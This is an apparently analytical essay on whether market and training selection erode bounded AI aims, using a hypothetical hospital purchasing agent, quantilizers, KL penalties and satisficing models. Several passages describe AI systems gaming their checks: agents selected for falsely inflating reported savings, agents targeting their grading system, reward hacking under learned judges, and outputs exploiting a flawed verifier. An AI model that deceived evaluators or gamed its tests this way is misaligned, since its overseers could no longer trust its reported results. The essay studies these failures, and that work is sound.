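Soon after Hendrycks's paper appeared, the economist Tyler Cowen raised the role of customers in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* on Marginal Revolution. He complained that the paper reached such an extreme conclusion through verbal argument. He asked for a formal model in which people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least at first, and can use contracts to shape what AIs do, as employers do with staff. Cowen doubted that everyone wants ruthless assistants and said he didn't want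 one himself.

Formal models have since appeared, including one in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026). *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* presents another, in which selection can favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either behaviour alone.

Pleasing customers can conflict with showing restraint. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI has no drive to dominate because people select it for usefulness, which makes it submissive or even sycophantic. A submissive purchasing agent would stop at 10 percent if the hospital asked it to, but it would drop that limit just as readily if the finance director then asked for every possible saving. An agent with a built-in limit would have to refuse her. Selection for docility makes agents less likely to defy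 their owners, but it favours bounded aims only when owners want them. Boudry himself describes current AIs as "annoyingly risk-averse", and if many users agree with him, some customer pressure already works against caution.

Müller and his co-authors give the example of sugar beet, which people bred for more and more sucrose. The beet doesn't maximize anything, so a breeder can push a trait as far as possible without producing a maximizer. A developer could do the same with reliability, by selecting purchasing agents that meet a 10 percent savings target in more and more hospitals with fewer and fewer shortages. It would have good reason to if hospitals paid for predictable budgets and full stockrooms. If they instead paid a share of the savings, the easiest agent to breed would be one that always looked for more savings.

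Hospitals would also need to know whether the limit was still in place after the latest update. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of the agents' instructions, memory, tools and reward models, so that regulators can tell when an AI system has become capable of evolving. The same records could show a hospital in which version of the purchasing agent "by 10 percent" was changed to "as far as you can".

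## Models of selection with fast copying, shared losses and visible objectives

Suppose that half of all purchasing agents are ten-percent agents and half are cost minimizers, and that the cost minimizers multiply 2 percent faster in every copying round. A copying round is the time in which hospitals renew or cancel their agents and developers start new copies. The ratio of cost minimizers to ten-percent agents starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.02 per round. When it reaches 99, the ten-percent agent is down to 1 percent of the population. If that takes *n* rounds, then 1.02ⁿ = 99, and

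*n* = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.02 = 4.595 ÷ 0.0198 ≈ 232.

This takes more than two centuries with one round a year, but less than eight months with one round a day. With an advantage of only 0.1 percent, it would take about 4,600 rounds, or less than thirteen years of daily copying.

Hospitals with annual contracts can't switch agents every day. Daily rounds of selection are more plausible on a platform that gives each new job to whichever agent did best on the last one, or inside a developer's training runs. A disadvantage that hardly matters in the market for contracts could therefore eliminate a design in a training loop.

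### Losses that hit every copy at once

Copies of one agent behave alike, so they can all fail together. Suppose every cost minimizer has dropped its backup syringe supplier and relies on the same cheap supplier. When that supplier fails, 90 percent of the hospitals using the cost minimizer cancel it. This shared loss multiplies the ratio of cost minimizers to ten-percent agents by 0.1.

On a logarithmic scale, a normal round adds ln 1.02 = 0.0198 to the cost minimizer's lead, and a shared loss subtracts ln 10 = 2.303. If the chance of a shared loss is *p* per round, the lead changes by an average of 0.0198 − 2.303*p* per round. The average change is zero when *p* = 0.0198 ÷ 2.303 = 0.0086, or about one loss every 116 rounds. If losses are more frequent, the ten-percent agent wins in the long run.

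Averaging the number of copies over all possible histories gives a different answer, because the ratio's expected growth factor, 1.02 × (1 − 0.9*p*), stays above 1 until *p* reaches about 2.2 percent. When *p* is 1.5 percent, the average still favours the cost minimizer, but only because of a few histories with very few losses. In almost all long histories, the ten-percent agent ends up ahead, for the same reason that Blume and Easley's markets favour the investor whose wealth grows fastest. The 2.2 percent threshold would apply if the copies relied on different suppliers that failed at different times, because a large population would then lose about the same small fraction in every round.

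Fast copying weakens this protection because the cost minimizer's advantage grows with each round, while shorter rounds don't make suppliers fail more often. If a supplier failure happens once every ten years on average, the chance of one is 10 percent per round when rounds are yearly, far above the 0.86 percent threshold, but only about 0.03 percent when rounds are daily, far below it.

The loss may also come too late to save the ten-percent agent. If the chance of a loss is 1 percent per round, that agent should win eventually, but there is about a 10 percent chance that the first 232 rounds pass without any loss (0.99²³²). If its developer withdraws it when its share falls to 1 percent, it can't benefit from a later syringe shortage.

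The example also assumes that nobody learns from the first failure. But the cost minimizer's developer could count empty stockrooms as a cost, and the next version would keep a backup supplier while still pursuing every other saving. Shared losses would then select against that one mistake rather than against maximizing. Shared losses protect bounded designs best when each failure comes from a different source that developers didn't foresee.

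### When the environment sometimes rewards restraint

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Thomas Brennan, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao study an extreme case in which copies that make the wrong choice leave no successors. Each copy chooses between completing its task and observing a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant asked for a sensitive document can send it or withhold it. The environment rewards completing the task in 80 percent of rounds and good conduct in the other 20 percent. In each round the same choice is rewarded for all copies, and each copy that made it produces *m* new ones.

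If a share *f* of the copies completes the task, the population multiplies by *mf* when the environment rewards the task and by *m*(1 − *f*) when it rewards conduct. Its long-run growth rate is

ln *m* + 0.8 ln *f* + 0.2 ln(1 − *f*),

which is highest at *f* = 0.8. The fastest-growing population therefore takes each action as often as the environment rewards it. This isn't best for an individual copy, which earns a reward only 68 percent of the time in such a population (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80 percent if it always completes the task. But if every copy always completes the task, the whole population disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct, after five rounds on average.

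If the environment rewards an action with frequency *p* and a fraction *f* of the copies take it, the population forgoes growth of *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)) per round. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two frequencies, the same measure used in a KL penalty. For example, if completing the task is rewarded in 80 percent of rounds but 90 percent of the copies complete it, the population forgoes 0.044 per round. After 100 rounds, it is only about 1 percent as large as a population in which 80 percent of the copies complete the task.

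The model concerns conduct rules, so applying it to bounded aims requires also assuming that hospitals punish overreach in some rounds and stopping early in others. If they punished overreach in one round in five, the fastest-growing product line would contain one ten-percent agent for every four cost minimizers, so bounded designs would survive as a minority. A line of only ten-percent agents would also die out, the first time hospitals punished stopping early.

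Even this result depends on the losses being nearly total. Brennan, Lo and Zhao show that if copies that break a rule keep 10 percent of their successors, the best share of task-completing copies rises from 80 to 89 percent. If they keep 20 percent or more, it is best for every copy to complete the task every time. The losses must also be shared. When the state is common to all copies only half the time, the best share is 88 percent, and when each copy faces an independent state, it is 100 percent.

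Training can remove any reward for restraint. In a sandbox where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task, a copy that follows a conduct rule instead adds nothing to its policy's growth, and a task-only policy grows fastest. The same policy dies out once it enters an environment where conduct sometimes counts, so success in the sandbox is poor evidence of success in deployment.

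A product that starts out restrained may lose that restraint during further training. Brennan, Lo and Zhao analyse a learner that counts how often each action has earned a reward. If the learner has met a situation 100 times among humans who never reward breaking a rule, it needs another 100 encounters in a task-only sandbox before it breaks the rule at least half the time. But after only 12 sandbox encounters, it is more likely than not to have broken the rule at least once. A learner that gives most weight to recent experience can reverse its behaviour within seven encounters, however long its earlier training lasted.

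Their experiments with small neural networks show a similar difference. A network that kept training on its whole history broke rules about 12 percent of the time after 21 sandbox encounters with each situation. Comparable networks trained only on the newest data broke them more than 97 percent of the time after three or four encounters. If larger models behave similarly, a developer could slow the loss of a bounded aim by mixing old training examples into each new round, but would need a commercial reason to keep doing so.

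An absolute prohibition can't gradually weaken in this model, but it can be wrong. If humans reward breaking the rule in 5 percent of cases, a lineage that never breaks it dies out after 20 encounters on average. The hospital equivalent would be an agent that refuses to save more than 10 percent even when the hospital is about to run out of money.

### When agents design their successors

Selection among existing designs is slow if good ones are rare. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares it with two faster processes. In one, agents learn and pass on what they learn. In the other, they also generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning works well enough, this self-directed search adapts fastest, and more variants always speed it up, although on hard problems the gain approaches a ceiling.

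If the evaluator's target is wrong, testing more variants brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but perhaps only slowly. A developer that scores thousands of purchasing agents on annual spending could therefore select one that cuts spending regardless of the consequences, long before any hospital runs out of syringes.

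Harris models agents that design their own descendants. Each program on a branching tree has fixed probabilities of producing various successors. Humans can't control these probabilities, but they do control fitness, which here means how much computing power they give to each program's descendants. The model fits a developer that lets its agents write the next version but decides which versions to run.

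Which line wins in the long run depends on the fitness of its successors, not on its immediate fitness. Suppose one purchasing agent has a fitness of 3 but designs successors with a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 2 and so do all its successors. After one round, the first line leads by 3 to 2. After ten rounds, it still has 3 units and the second has 1,024. Harris calls a line's long-run growth factor its lineage exponent, defined as the geometric mean, over the generations, of the average fitness of a program's descendants. In this example it is 1 for the first line and 2 for the second. A ten-percent agent could therefore outlast a more profitable rival if it designed better successors, but the model doesn't imply that it would.

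Under a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, average fitness never falls when selection acts without mutation. Harris shows that this does not hold in general for programs that design their own successors. If every program designs just one successor, slightly worse than itself, fitness falls forever because there are no better successors to select.

Almost the whole population eventually has a fitness close to the highest reachable level if fitness has a finite upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and only ever produces further copies of itself. Locked copies preserve the best design found so far while other lines change, so selection can always return to it. Without an upper limit on fitness, programs with very low fitness can remain a large share of the population.

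Developers could come close to meeting the locking condition by reserving some computing power for exact copies of each version. This would make selection more reliable. As with training rewards, whether selection eliminated the ten-percent agent would depend on whether humans kept allotting more computing power for greater savings beyond 10 percent.

Buyers and developers also have to measure savings, and a program can deceive them. In another version of Harris's model, a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success at deceiving human evaluators, and programs inherit the two traits independently. Under the locking condition, both rise to their highest reachable levels. For example, a purchasing agent could save a hospital €80,000 and falsely claim another €40,000 by comparing its deals with inflated list prices. If the hospital rewards the reported total, selection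 favours both the real and the false savings.

Harris suggests replacing human judgment with objective tests, which would remove the reward for deceiving people but not the reward for exploiting the tests. Test exploitation is a serious problem, as OpenAI's 2026 evaluation showed when agents targeted their grading system. An automated count of euros saved would also leave out the risks that the ten-percent agent avoided.

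### Aims that rivals can see

In Harris's model, lines of agents don't respond to one another strategically. Where agents do respond strategically, an agent can profit from an aim other than maximizing its owner's profit, provided that its rivals know its aim.

John Vickers showed in 1985 that a firm's owners can earn more by handing decisions to a manager who doesn't simply maximize profit, because competitors adjust to the manager's aim. Economists call this strategic delegation. In 1987 Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed that the best aim for the manager depends on how firms compete. If firms choose how much to produce, owners gain from a manager who puts extra weight on sales, because rivals expect the firm to produce more and cut their own output. Owners of firms that compete on price gain from a manager who puts less weight on sales, because that manager sets higher prices and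 rivals raise theirs in response.

Suppose AI agents set the prices of two competing brands of gloves. Each firm's unit sales equal 100 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, and production costs nothing. If both agents maximize profit, each charges €33.33 and earns €2,222. Firm A then switches to an agent that puts less weight on sales and charges €35.71.

| | Firm A earns | Firm B earns |
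|---|---|---|
| **Both agents maximize profit** | €2,222 | €2,222 |
| **A's agent is restrained, and B knows it** | €2,232 | €2,302 |
| **A's agent is restrained, and B doesn't know** | €2,211 | €2,302 |

When B knows about A's restraint, B's best price rises from €33.33 to €33.93, which more than makes up for what A loses through the restraint. A loses money if B doesn't know, because B then keeps its price at €33.33.

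Firm B gains more from A's restraint than A does. If investors compared only these two firms, they would back B. But if many such pairs competed in separate markets, A's €2,232 would exceed the usual €2,222, and its design could spread. Whether restraint survives thus depends partly on whether an agent is selected by comparison with its direct rival or with the whole industry.

Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel generalized the idea in 2007 by proving that in almost every game, a player can gain from some departure from maximizing their own payoff because of how opponents react. Selection that favours higher payoffs therefore won't eliminate all such departures. They also showed that pure payoff maximizers need not take over when players observe each other's aims imperfectly.

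This is a strong objection to the claim that competition always produces profit maximizers, but only limited support for bounded designs. The profitable departure from profit maximization may be towards more aggression, as when firms compete on quantity. The players in these models also still maximize something, even if it isn't their own profit, and none stops once a result is good enough.

A visible limit can even be a handicap. If a glove supplier knows that the ten-percent agent will accept any 10 percent discount, it has no reason to offer 12. But suppliers may avoid a hospital whose agent demands every concession and pays on the last legal day. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argues that maximizers do at least as well as satisficers, but he excludes cases in which other agents penalize maximizers for being maximizers. A commenter added that a satisficer might make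 modest demands because larger ones would provoke opposition.

Rivals can see some AI objectives, but not reliably. A developer can publish an agent's instructions, and competitors can buy access to the product and test it thousands of times. Tests show how the agent usually behaves, which may be enough for a rival that sets prices against it every day, but they show less about how it behaves in rare, high-stakes situations. Reading the source code may also be inconclusive. Harris assumes that humans may be unable to tell from the code how useful or harmful a program is.

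A published aim must also be hard to change. Firm A would do best if B believed that A's agent was restrained and raised B's own price in response, after which A could secretly restore the profit maximizer. If B expects this, it will ignore the announcement. A court can at least enforce a human manager's contract, whereas a developer can change an agent's instructions between negotiations. Strategic delegation is therefore most likely to protect bounded designs where an outside party can confirm which version is running, or where the same agents interact often enough that a secret change soon shows up in their behaviour.

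### Whether bounded agents build bounded successors

Even a visible, profitable limit disappears if a bounded agent designs a successor without one. A satisficer can do this, as *not all non maximisers become maximisers* points out. If the ten-percent agent hands its job to a cost minimizer that nobody switches off, the minimizer will keep cutting costs after the target is met.

Telling the agent to stay permanently above its threshold doesn't solve the problem. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* points out that such an agent could reach the threshold and then blind itself or shut down, because its expected score can't fall if it receives no new information. For example, a purchasing agent with this aim might stop reading invoices.

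Another commenter suggested an aim with a ceiling as well as a floor, such as a score of 1 for an expected number of paperclips between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. An agent with this aim would have a reason not to build a paperclip maximizer, which would overshoot the range. Armstrong replied, correctly, that this is just a maximizer with a bounded utility function, but the agent would still have a reason to keep its successors within limits. However, a ceiling on savings would also give a purchasing agent a reason to turn down a free box of gloves if accepting it would push savings too high. *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* introduces the doubly bounded satisficer, which also has a lower and an upper bound. It doesn't turn into a maximizer, at least not directly, but the post concedes that it isn't directly useful for anything.

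Quantilizers have a similar weakness. A quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method of choosing when it improves itself or builds another agent. What it builds depends on its base distribution. Suppose it chooses its successor at random from the top tenth of the designs that engineers ordinarily produce. If one design in a thousand is a maximizer, and all the maximizers rank in that top tenth, it has a 1 percent chance of choosing one. Over 100 such successions, the chance of getting at least one maximizer is 63 percent. If a tenth of ordinary designs are maximizers and they score highest, the quantilizer will build one at the first succession.

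Developers can avoid the problem by allowing a bounded agent to make only exact copies of itself, like the locked lines in Harris's model. The limit then survives every round of copying, but the agent never improves, while its rivals keep redesigning themselves. A locked ten-percent agent can keep its hospital customers only as long as they are satisfied with what it already delivers.

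## What quantilization, KL penalties and aspiration targets cost in performance

The ten-percent agent saves its hospital €80,000 a year less than the cost minimizer does. The performance lost by limiting an agent's effort is harder to state. For a quantilizer, a short calculation gives the loss. For KL penalties, AI developers have published training results with and without the penalty, and these come closest to measuring how much performance is lost to mild optimization in practice.

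### The price of a quantilizer's guarantee

A quantilizer's base distribution gives each action *a* a probability γ(*a*). Because the quantilizer picks only from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to γ, every action in that fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm an action does, which is never negative, and let *Q*(*a*) be the quantilizer's probability of choosing it. Then

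expected harm = Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (γ(*a*)/*q*) *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × expected harm under the base distribution.

This is Jessica Taylor's bound, which is useful because it holds even if nobody knows *c*. With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer chooses plans that leave a hospital without syringes at most ten times as often as ordinary purchasers do, even if such plans rank high because they are cheap. A maximizer would choose one every time if it ranked first. But the guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If one in 20 ordinary plans is ruinous, the same quantilizer could choose a ruinous plan half the time.

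Suppose the savings from ordinary plans follow a normal distribution, with a mean of €50,000 a year and a standard deviation of €30,000. The top tenth of plans average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 saves about €103,000 on average. A maximizer that picks the best of 1,000 such plans saves about €147,000 on average. The quantilizer saves 30 percent less than the maximizer, a difference that a buyer who looks only at annual spending would notice.

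How much performance quantilization loses depends heavily on how savings are distributed across plans. If the top tenth of plans all save about the same, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 loses almost nothing. If one plan in 100,000 saves ten times as much as any other, the same quantilizer picks it only once in 10,000 tries. That plan may be brilliant, or it may look brilliant because the objective leaves something out, and a quantilizer cannot distinguish the two cases.

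Drawing ten plans from the base distribution and using the best one is simpler and gives nearly the same result. Each draw adds at most γ(*a*) to the probability of choosing plan *a*, so no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The mean gain is 1.54 standard deviations. Any developer can do this with an ordinary language model.

The bound weakens quickly if an agent quantilizes each decision separately. Each decision can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by 1/*q*, so *n* decisions can multiply it by (1/*q*)ⁿ. With *q* = 0.1, a ruinous sequence of five purchases can be 100,000 times as likely as it would be from an ordinary purchaser. To keep the overall factor at 10, the agent would need a *q* of about 0.63 for each purchase, which cuts the mean gain per purchase from 1.755 to 0.60 standard deviations.

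An agent does better if it ranks complete five-purchase plans and draws one from the top tenth. If the purchases are independent and equally variable, this gains 3.9 times the standard deviation of a single purchase, compared with 3.0 for five separate draws under the same guarantee. But an agent can rarely plan a year's purchases in advance, because suppliers respond and prices change. If it instead quantilizes several hundred decisions a year one by one, the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

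### A limit on the average departure

A KL penalty charges a model for its average departure from the base distribution, whereas a quantilizer limits the departure for every single action. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the mathematics. For a policy π, which gives each output a probability, training maximizes

*J*(π) = E[*r*] − β KL(π‖γ),

where *r* is the reward, β is the weight of the penalty, and KL(π‖γ) is the average of ln(π/γ) over the policy's own outputs. The same objective can also take the form

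*J*(π) = β[ln *Z* − KL(π‖*p*)], with *p*(*a*) = γ(*a*) e^(*r*(*a*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy has no effect on ln *Z*, and KL(π‖*p*) is never negative and equals zero only when π = *p*. So *p* is the unique best policy. It multiplies each action's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

If scores under γ follow a standard normal distribution, scores under *p* are also normal, with the same spread and a mean of 1/β. The divergence of *p* from γ is 1/(2β²). A quantilizer's divergence is ln(1/*q*), since every action it can choose is 1/*q* times as likely as under γ. The two methods can therefore be compared at equal divergence, with gains measured in standard deviations.

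| *q* | Most that any action's probability can grow under the quantilizer | Quantilizer's mean gain | KL-penalized policy's mean gain at the same divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 2 times | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| **0.1** | 10 times | 1.755 | 2.15 |
| **0.01** | 100 times | 2.67 | 3.03 |
| **0.001** | 1,000 times | 3.37 | 3.72 |

At *q* = 0.1, both designs diverge from the base distribution by 2.30 nats (units of divergence based on natural logarithms). The KL-penalized policy gains 2.15 standard deviations, the most any policy can gain at that divergence. The quantilizer gains 0.39 standard deviations less because of its cap.

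When scores have no upper limit, the KL-penalized policy has no cap on how much more likely it can make an action. In this example, it makes an action that scores five standard deviations above the mean about 4,600 times as likely. More extreme cases are possible because KL divergence is an average, so a very large increase in a rare action's probability can add little to it. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one disastrous action from one in a billion to one in 100 and otherwise behaves like the base distribution. Its divergence is only 0.15 nats, though the action has become ten million times as likely. A designer who worries mainly about rare disasters should therefore prefer the quantilizer, even though it scores lower.

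The difference largely disappears when the reward is only pass or fail. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the "filtered model", which is the base model restricted to outputs that pass. This model is a quantilizer whose *q* equals the base model's pass rate. It passes every time, so it loses no performance by the developer's own measure. Its safety guarantee weakens as the task gets harder for the base model. If the base model passes 20 percent of the time, no output becomes more than five times as likely, but if it passes once in 10,000 tries, an output can become 10,000 times as likely.

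How much a fixed KL penalty lowers performance also depends on the task's difficulty. With β = 0.1, the best policy passes 99.98 percent of the time if the base model passes 20 percent of the time, but only 69 percent of the time if the base model passes once in 10,000 tries. The penalty therefore lowers performance most on tasks that the base model almost never completes, which are often the ones where developers most want improvement.

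### From learned rewards to checkable ones

KL penalties became standard in language-model training when rewards came mostly from a second model that predicted human preferences. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when training pushes too hard on such a reward. They used one model as the true judge and trained reward models on its judgments. As training went on, the language model's score from its reward model kept rising, but its score from the true judge began to fall. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2022 study found no measurable improvement in the true judge's score from adding a KL penalty.

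Liu and colleagues found similar results with newer models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a judge that gave scores without reasoning first, using penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its designers intended, appeared at every weight. So when the reward came from a learned judge, the penalty did not reliably provide the protection that would have justified the lost performance.

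By 2025, much of reinforcement learning had moved to checkable rewards, where a program compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the KL penalty as unnecessary, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. The resulting model scored 50 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. An earlier DeepSeek model built on the same base had scored 47 percent with twice as many training steps.

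That result doesn't show how much the penalty had been reducing performance. The starting recipe, an algorithm called GRPO, scored 30 percent when the same team ran it, and *DAPO* attributes the 20-point improvement to five other changes. None of its published comparisons isolates the penalty's effect.

The change that helped most, adding 8 points, is more directly relevant to bounded aims. GRPO samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once every sampled answer is correct, none is above average and the question no longer contributes to training. *DAPO* therefore discards questions whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, and draws others until the batch is full. A pass/fail reward gives training a stopping point on each question, and the developer responded by finding more questions. In the hospital example, the equivalent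 would be to retrain the agent on a 15 percent target as soon as it reliably met the 10 percent one.

### What the ablations measured

The most careful experiments isolating the effect of the KL penalty are in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics with penalty weights between 0.05 and 1. Heavier penalties lowered accuracy, both on mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions outside the training material. They also trained a smaller model to predict a program's output from its input, or the reverse, and it did best with no penalty, ahead of every version trained with a weight of 0.1.

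This is direct evidence that the penalty reduces performance, but some of the reduction comes from how programmers implement it. Nobody can compute the divergence over all possible answers, so training software estimates it from a sample and either subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the training loss. The simplest estimate is ln(π/γ), where π is the current model and γ the reference model. Shah and colleagues show that subtracting this estimate from the reward pushes training in the right direction, but adding it to the loss has an average effect of exactly zero, so it contributes only noise and sometimes destabilizes training.

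GRPO popularized a different estimate of the KL divergence, which is added to the loss. Training with it is stable but doesn't optimize the intended objective. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the correct version beat it by an average of 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on the science questions for one model, and by 16 and 4 percent for the other. Developers who judged KL penalties by GRPO's version may have overestimated how much a correct one reduces performance.

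The penalty can also stabilize some kinds of training. To save time, developers often have some machines generate answers with slightly outdated copies of a model while others keep updating it. Shah and colleagues found that training this way could become unstable without a penalty, and that a well-implemented penalty with a weight of 0.005 stabilized it. They add that regularly replacing the reference model with a newer copy can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. However, these replacements remove the overall limit that mild optimization depends on. If each stage allows a gain of 2.15 standard deviations over the latest reference model, ten stages allow 21.5 over the original.

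In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) also needed the penalty to train models to answer questions about the layout of rooms shown in videos. Training easily collapsed without it, but a weight of just 0.0001 prevented this. The smaller model's average score rose from 23.3 to 35.4 percent. At that weight, though, a model could drift 1,000 nats from its starting point and lose only a tenth of a point of reward, so the penalty can hardly have limited where training ended up.

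The penalty didn't stop reward hacking either. The developers rewarded a format in which the model first described what it saw, but some answers left the description out. After they added a reward for length, some answers merely repeated the formatting tags. Both tricks are harmless, but they show that a penalty of this size does little to stop a model from exploiting an easy source of reward.

### A mild design or a stabilizer

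Competition may have already removed a mild design here. Developers were racing on public benchmarks, the penalty lowered scores, and some dropped it. Alternatively, the penalty may have been a safeguard against unreliable rewards and unstable training that developers removed where they no longer needed it.

The second reading fits better. Teams that needed the penalty to keep training stable kept it, though at weights too small to limit the model much. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of reward on the same small model, trained without a KL penalty, and the quality of the reward made the difference. When the reward came from running code against tests, training improved steadily, and after 100 steps answers still averaged about 5,300 tokens. When the model was rewarded for its own confidence, answers shrank from about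 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer, and the model lost much of its ability to reason.

KL-penalized models also lacked the kind of bound that the ten-percent agent has, because they maximized a reward minus a penalty and no score was high enough for them to stop. Dropping the penalty is therefore weak evidence that developers would drop a limited target, but it does show how such a decision gets made. *DAPO* explains the removal in one short paragraph and includes no test of how it affected behaviour that the reward didn't measure. The removal was the developers' choice and took one edit to the training objective, without a customer having to complain or a rival having to win a contract.

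Checkable rewards are also less reliable than they sound. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes a small model trained with GRPO to replace a string of digits according to rules, using a checking program that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the program accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 percent of the answers were correct.

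They also proved that no correction based only on the checker's verdicts can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without losing correct answers. Suppose two answers both pass, but only one is right. The training record would look the same if the other were right, so an adjustment that helps in one case hurts in the other. A KL penalty uses only the model and the checker, so it can't provide this guarantee. Human audits can help because they add information about which answers are correct. When auditors checked a quarter of the accepted answers and training used their findings, correctness rose to 95.2 percent.

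A quantilizer also couldn't distinguish right answers from errors that the checker accepts, but it would have done less damage. Moya and colleagues first trained their model on a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent errors that the checker accepts and 40 percent answers that it rejects. If the starting model reproduced that mixture, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.6 would pass every check and be right half the time, because it preserves the original balance among the answers that pass. Its measured score would match the maximizer's, and its true performance would be more than 20 times better. These results are calculated, since none of the training runs used a quantilizer.

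Hard optimization can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Dymetman cites growing evidence that models trained on pass/fail rewards get better at answering correctly on the first try but may solve fewer problems than the base model when both get many attempts. A small KL penalty should in principle prevent this by steering training towards the filtered model. But a model can't represent that distribution exactly in practice, and a small penalty then favours whichever available policy passes most often. In Dymetman's example, one policy passes 93 percent of the time and spreads its answers much as the base model does. Another passes 98 percent of the time but gives the same answer 88 percent of the time. Training selects the second policy whenever β, the weight on the KL penalty, is below about 0.06.

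A purchasing agent whose plans vary so little would give nearly every hospital the same one, which makes a shared loss more likely. A buyer who tests one copy for one year would see only the higher pass rate.

### Planning towards a target

Designs that aim at a target lose performance in a different way, because the designer sets the loss in advance. The planning algorithm of Dima and colleagues works in a finite environment where no situation recurs, and it needs a complete model of what each action can lead to. It first estimates which average results the agent could achieve from each situation. Calculating these exactly would be impractical, so the algorithm takes a few reference policies, one more than the number of quantities the user cares about, and treats any mixture of their results as achievable.

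The agent then gives each candidate action a target and chooses among the actions at random, with probabilities set so that the weighted average of those targets falls within the original target. After each action, it sets a new target for the remaining steps based on what happened. Suppose a hospital wants expected savings of €100,000, and the agent can choose a cautious contract that saves €60,000 or an aggressive one that saves €180,000. Choosing the aggressive contract with probability ⅓ meets the target, since ⅔ × 60,000 + ⅓ × 180,000 = 100,000.

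The algorithm guarantees that the average will meet the target if the target overlaps with what the reference policies can achieve. It doesn't guarantee any particular year's result, and in this example no year would bring savings of exactly €100,000. A hospital that chose a bounded agent to make its budget predictable might be disappointed. The designer can reduce the problem by adding quantities to the target, such as an acceptable range for days of stock, or by making caution one of the criteria for choosing actions.

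Computing power is not a serious obstacle, because preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations, and the time for each decision grows in proportion to the number of available actions. The method also requires a complete model, which is much harder to obtain in a real hospital. The hospital gives up the difference between its target and the most it could have saved, so it can choose how much performance it loses by setting the target.

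Dima and colleagues also note that aspirations can arise inside a system whose overall goal is to maximize something. A large task may be too complex to plan all at once, so a top-level planner divides it into subtasks and gives each an acceptable range of results. Bounded components could therefore remain common even in a market that rewarded only maximizers, but they would do little to limit the system as a whole.

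### When good enough saves exploration

Aiming lower can also save money by reducing search. Suppose a hospital could buy gloves from any of 20 suppliers, five of which are acceptable, and a trial order costs €2,000. A buyer who tests suppliers in random order and stops at the first acceptable one needs 3.5 trials on average, which cost €7,000. Testing all 20 costs €40,000. If the best supplier is €500 a month cheaper than the first acceptable one, the extra €33,000 takes five and a half years to recover, and prices will probably have changed by then.

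This is an advantage over exhaustive search, but not over a maximizer that accounts for the effort of searching and can estimate how much further trials would improve the result. A satisficer needs only a threshold, which is useful when nobody can make that estimate.

Researchers study this problem with "bandit" tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. They measure its regret, the total reward it forgoes by not always choosing the best option. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse a rule that values each option at

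(its share of past trials) × (its average reward so far − *S*),

where *S* is the aspiration level, and always picks the option with the highest value.

Say a hospital wants 90 percent of its orders to arrive on time. Supplier A has handled 80 of the last 100 orders, with 92 percent on time, and supplier B has handled 20, with 95 percent on time. A's value is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 and B's is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010, so the agent stays with A. If the hospital wants 97 percent instead, both suppliers fall short. A's value becomes −0.040 and B's −0.004, so the agent switches to B. The same formula makes the agent stick with a familiar option when it is satisfied and explore when it isn't.

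Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved earlier that this rule's total regret can stay finite however long the task lasts, whereas the regret of standard optimizing methods keeps growing slowly. The proof assumes an aspiration level between the average rewards of the best and second-best options. Only the best option meets such a level, so the satisficer is looking for the same option as a maximizer but has extra information about when to stop. The result shows how much that information helps and is not evidence that aiming lower improves performance.

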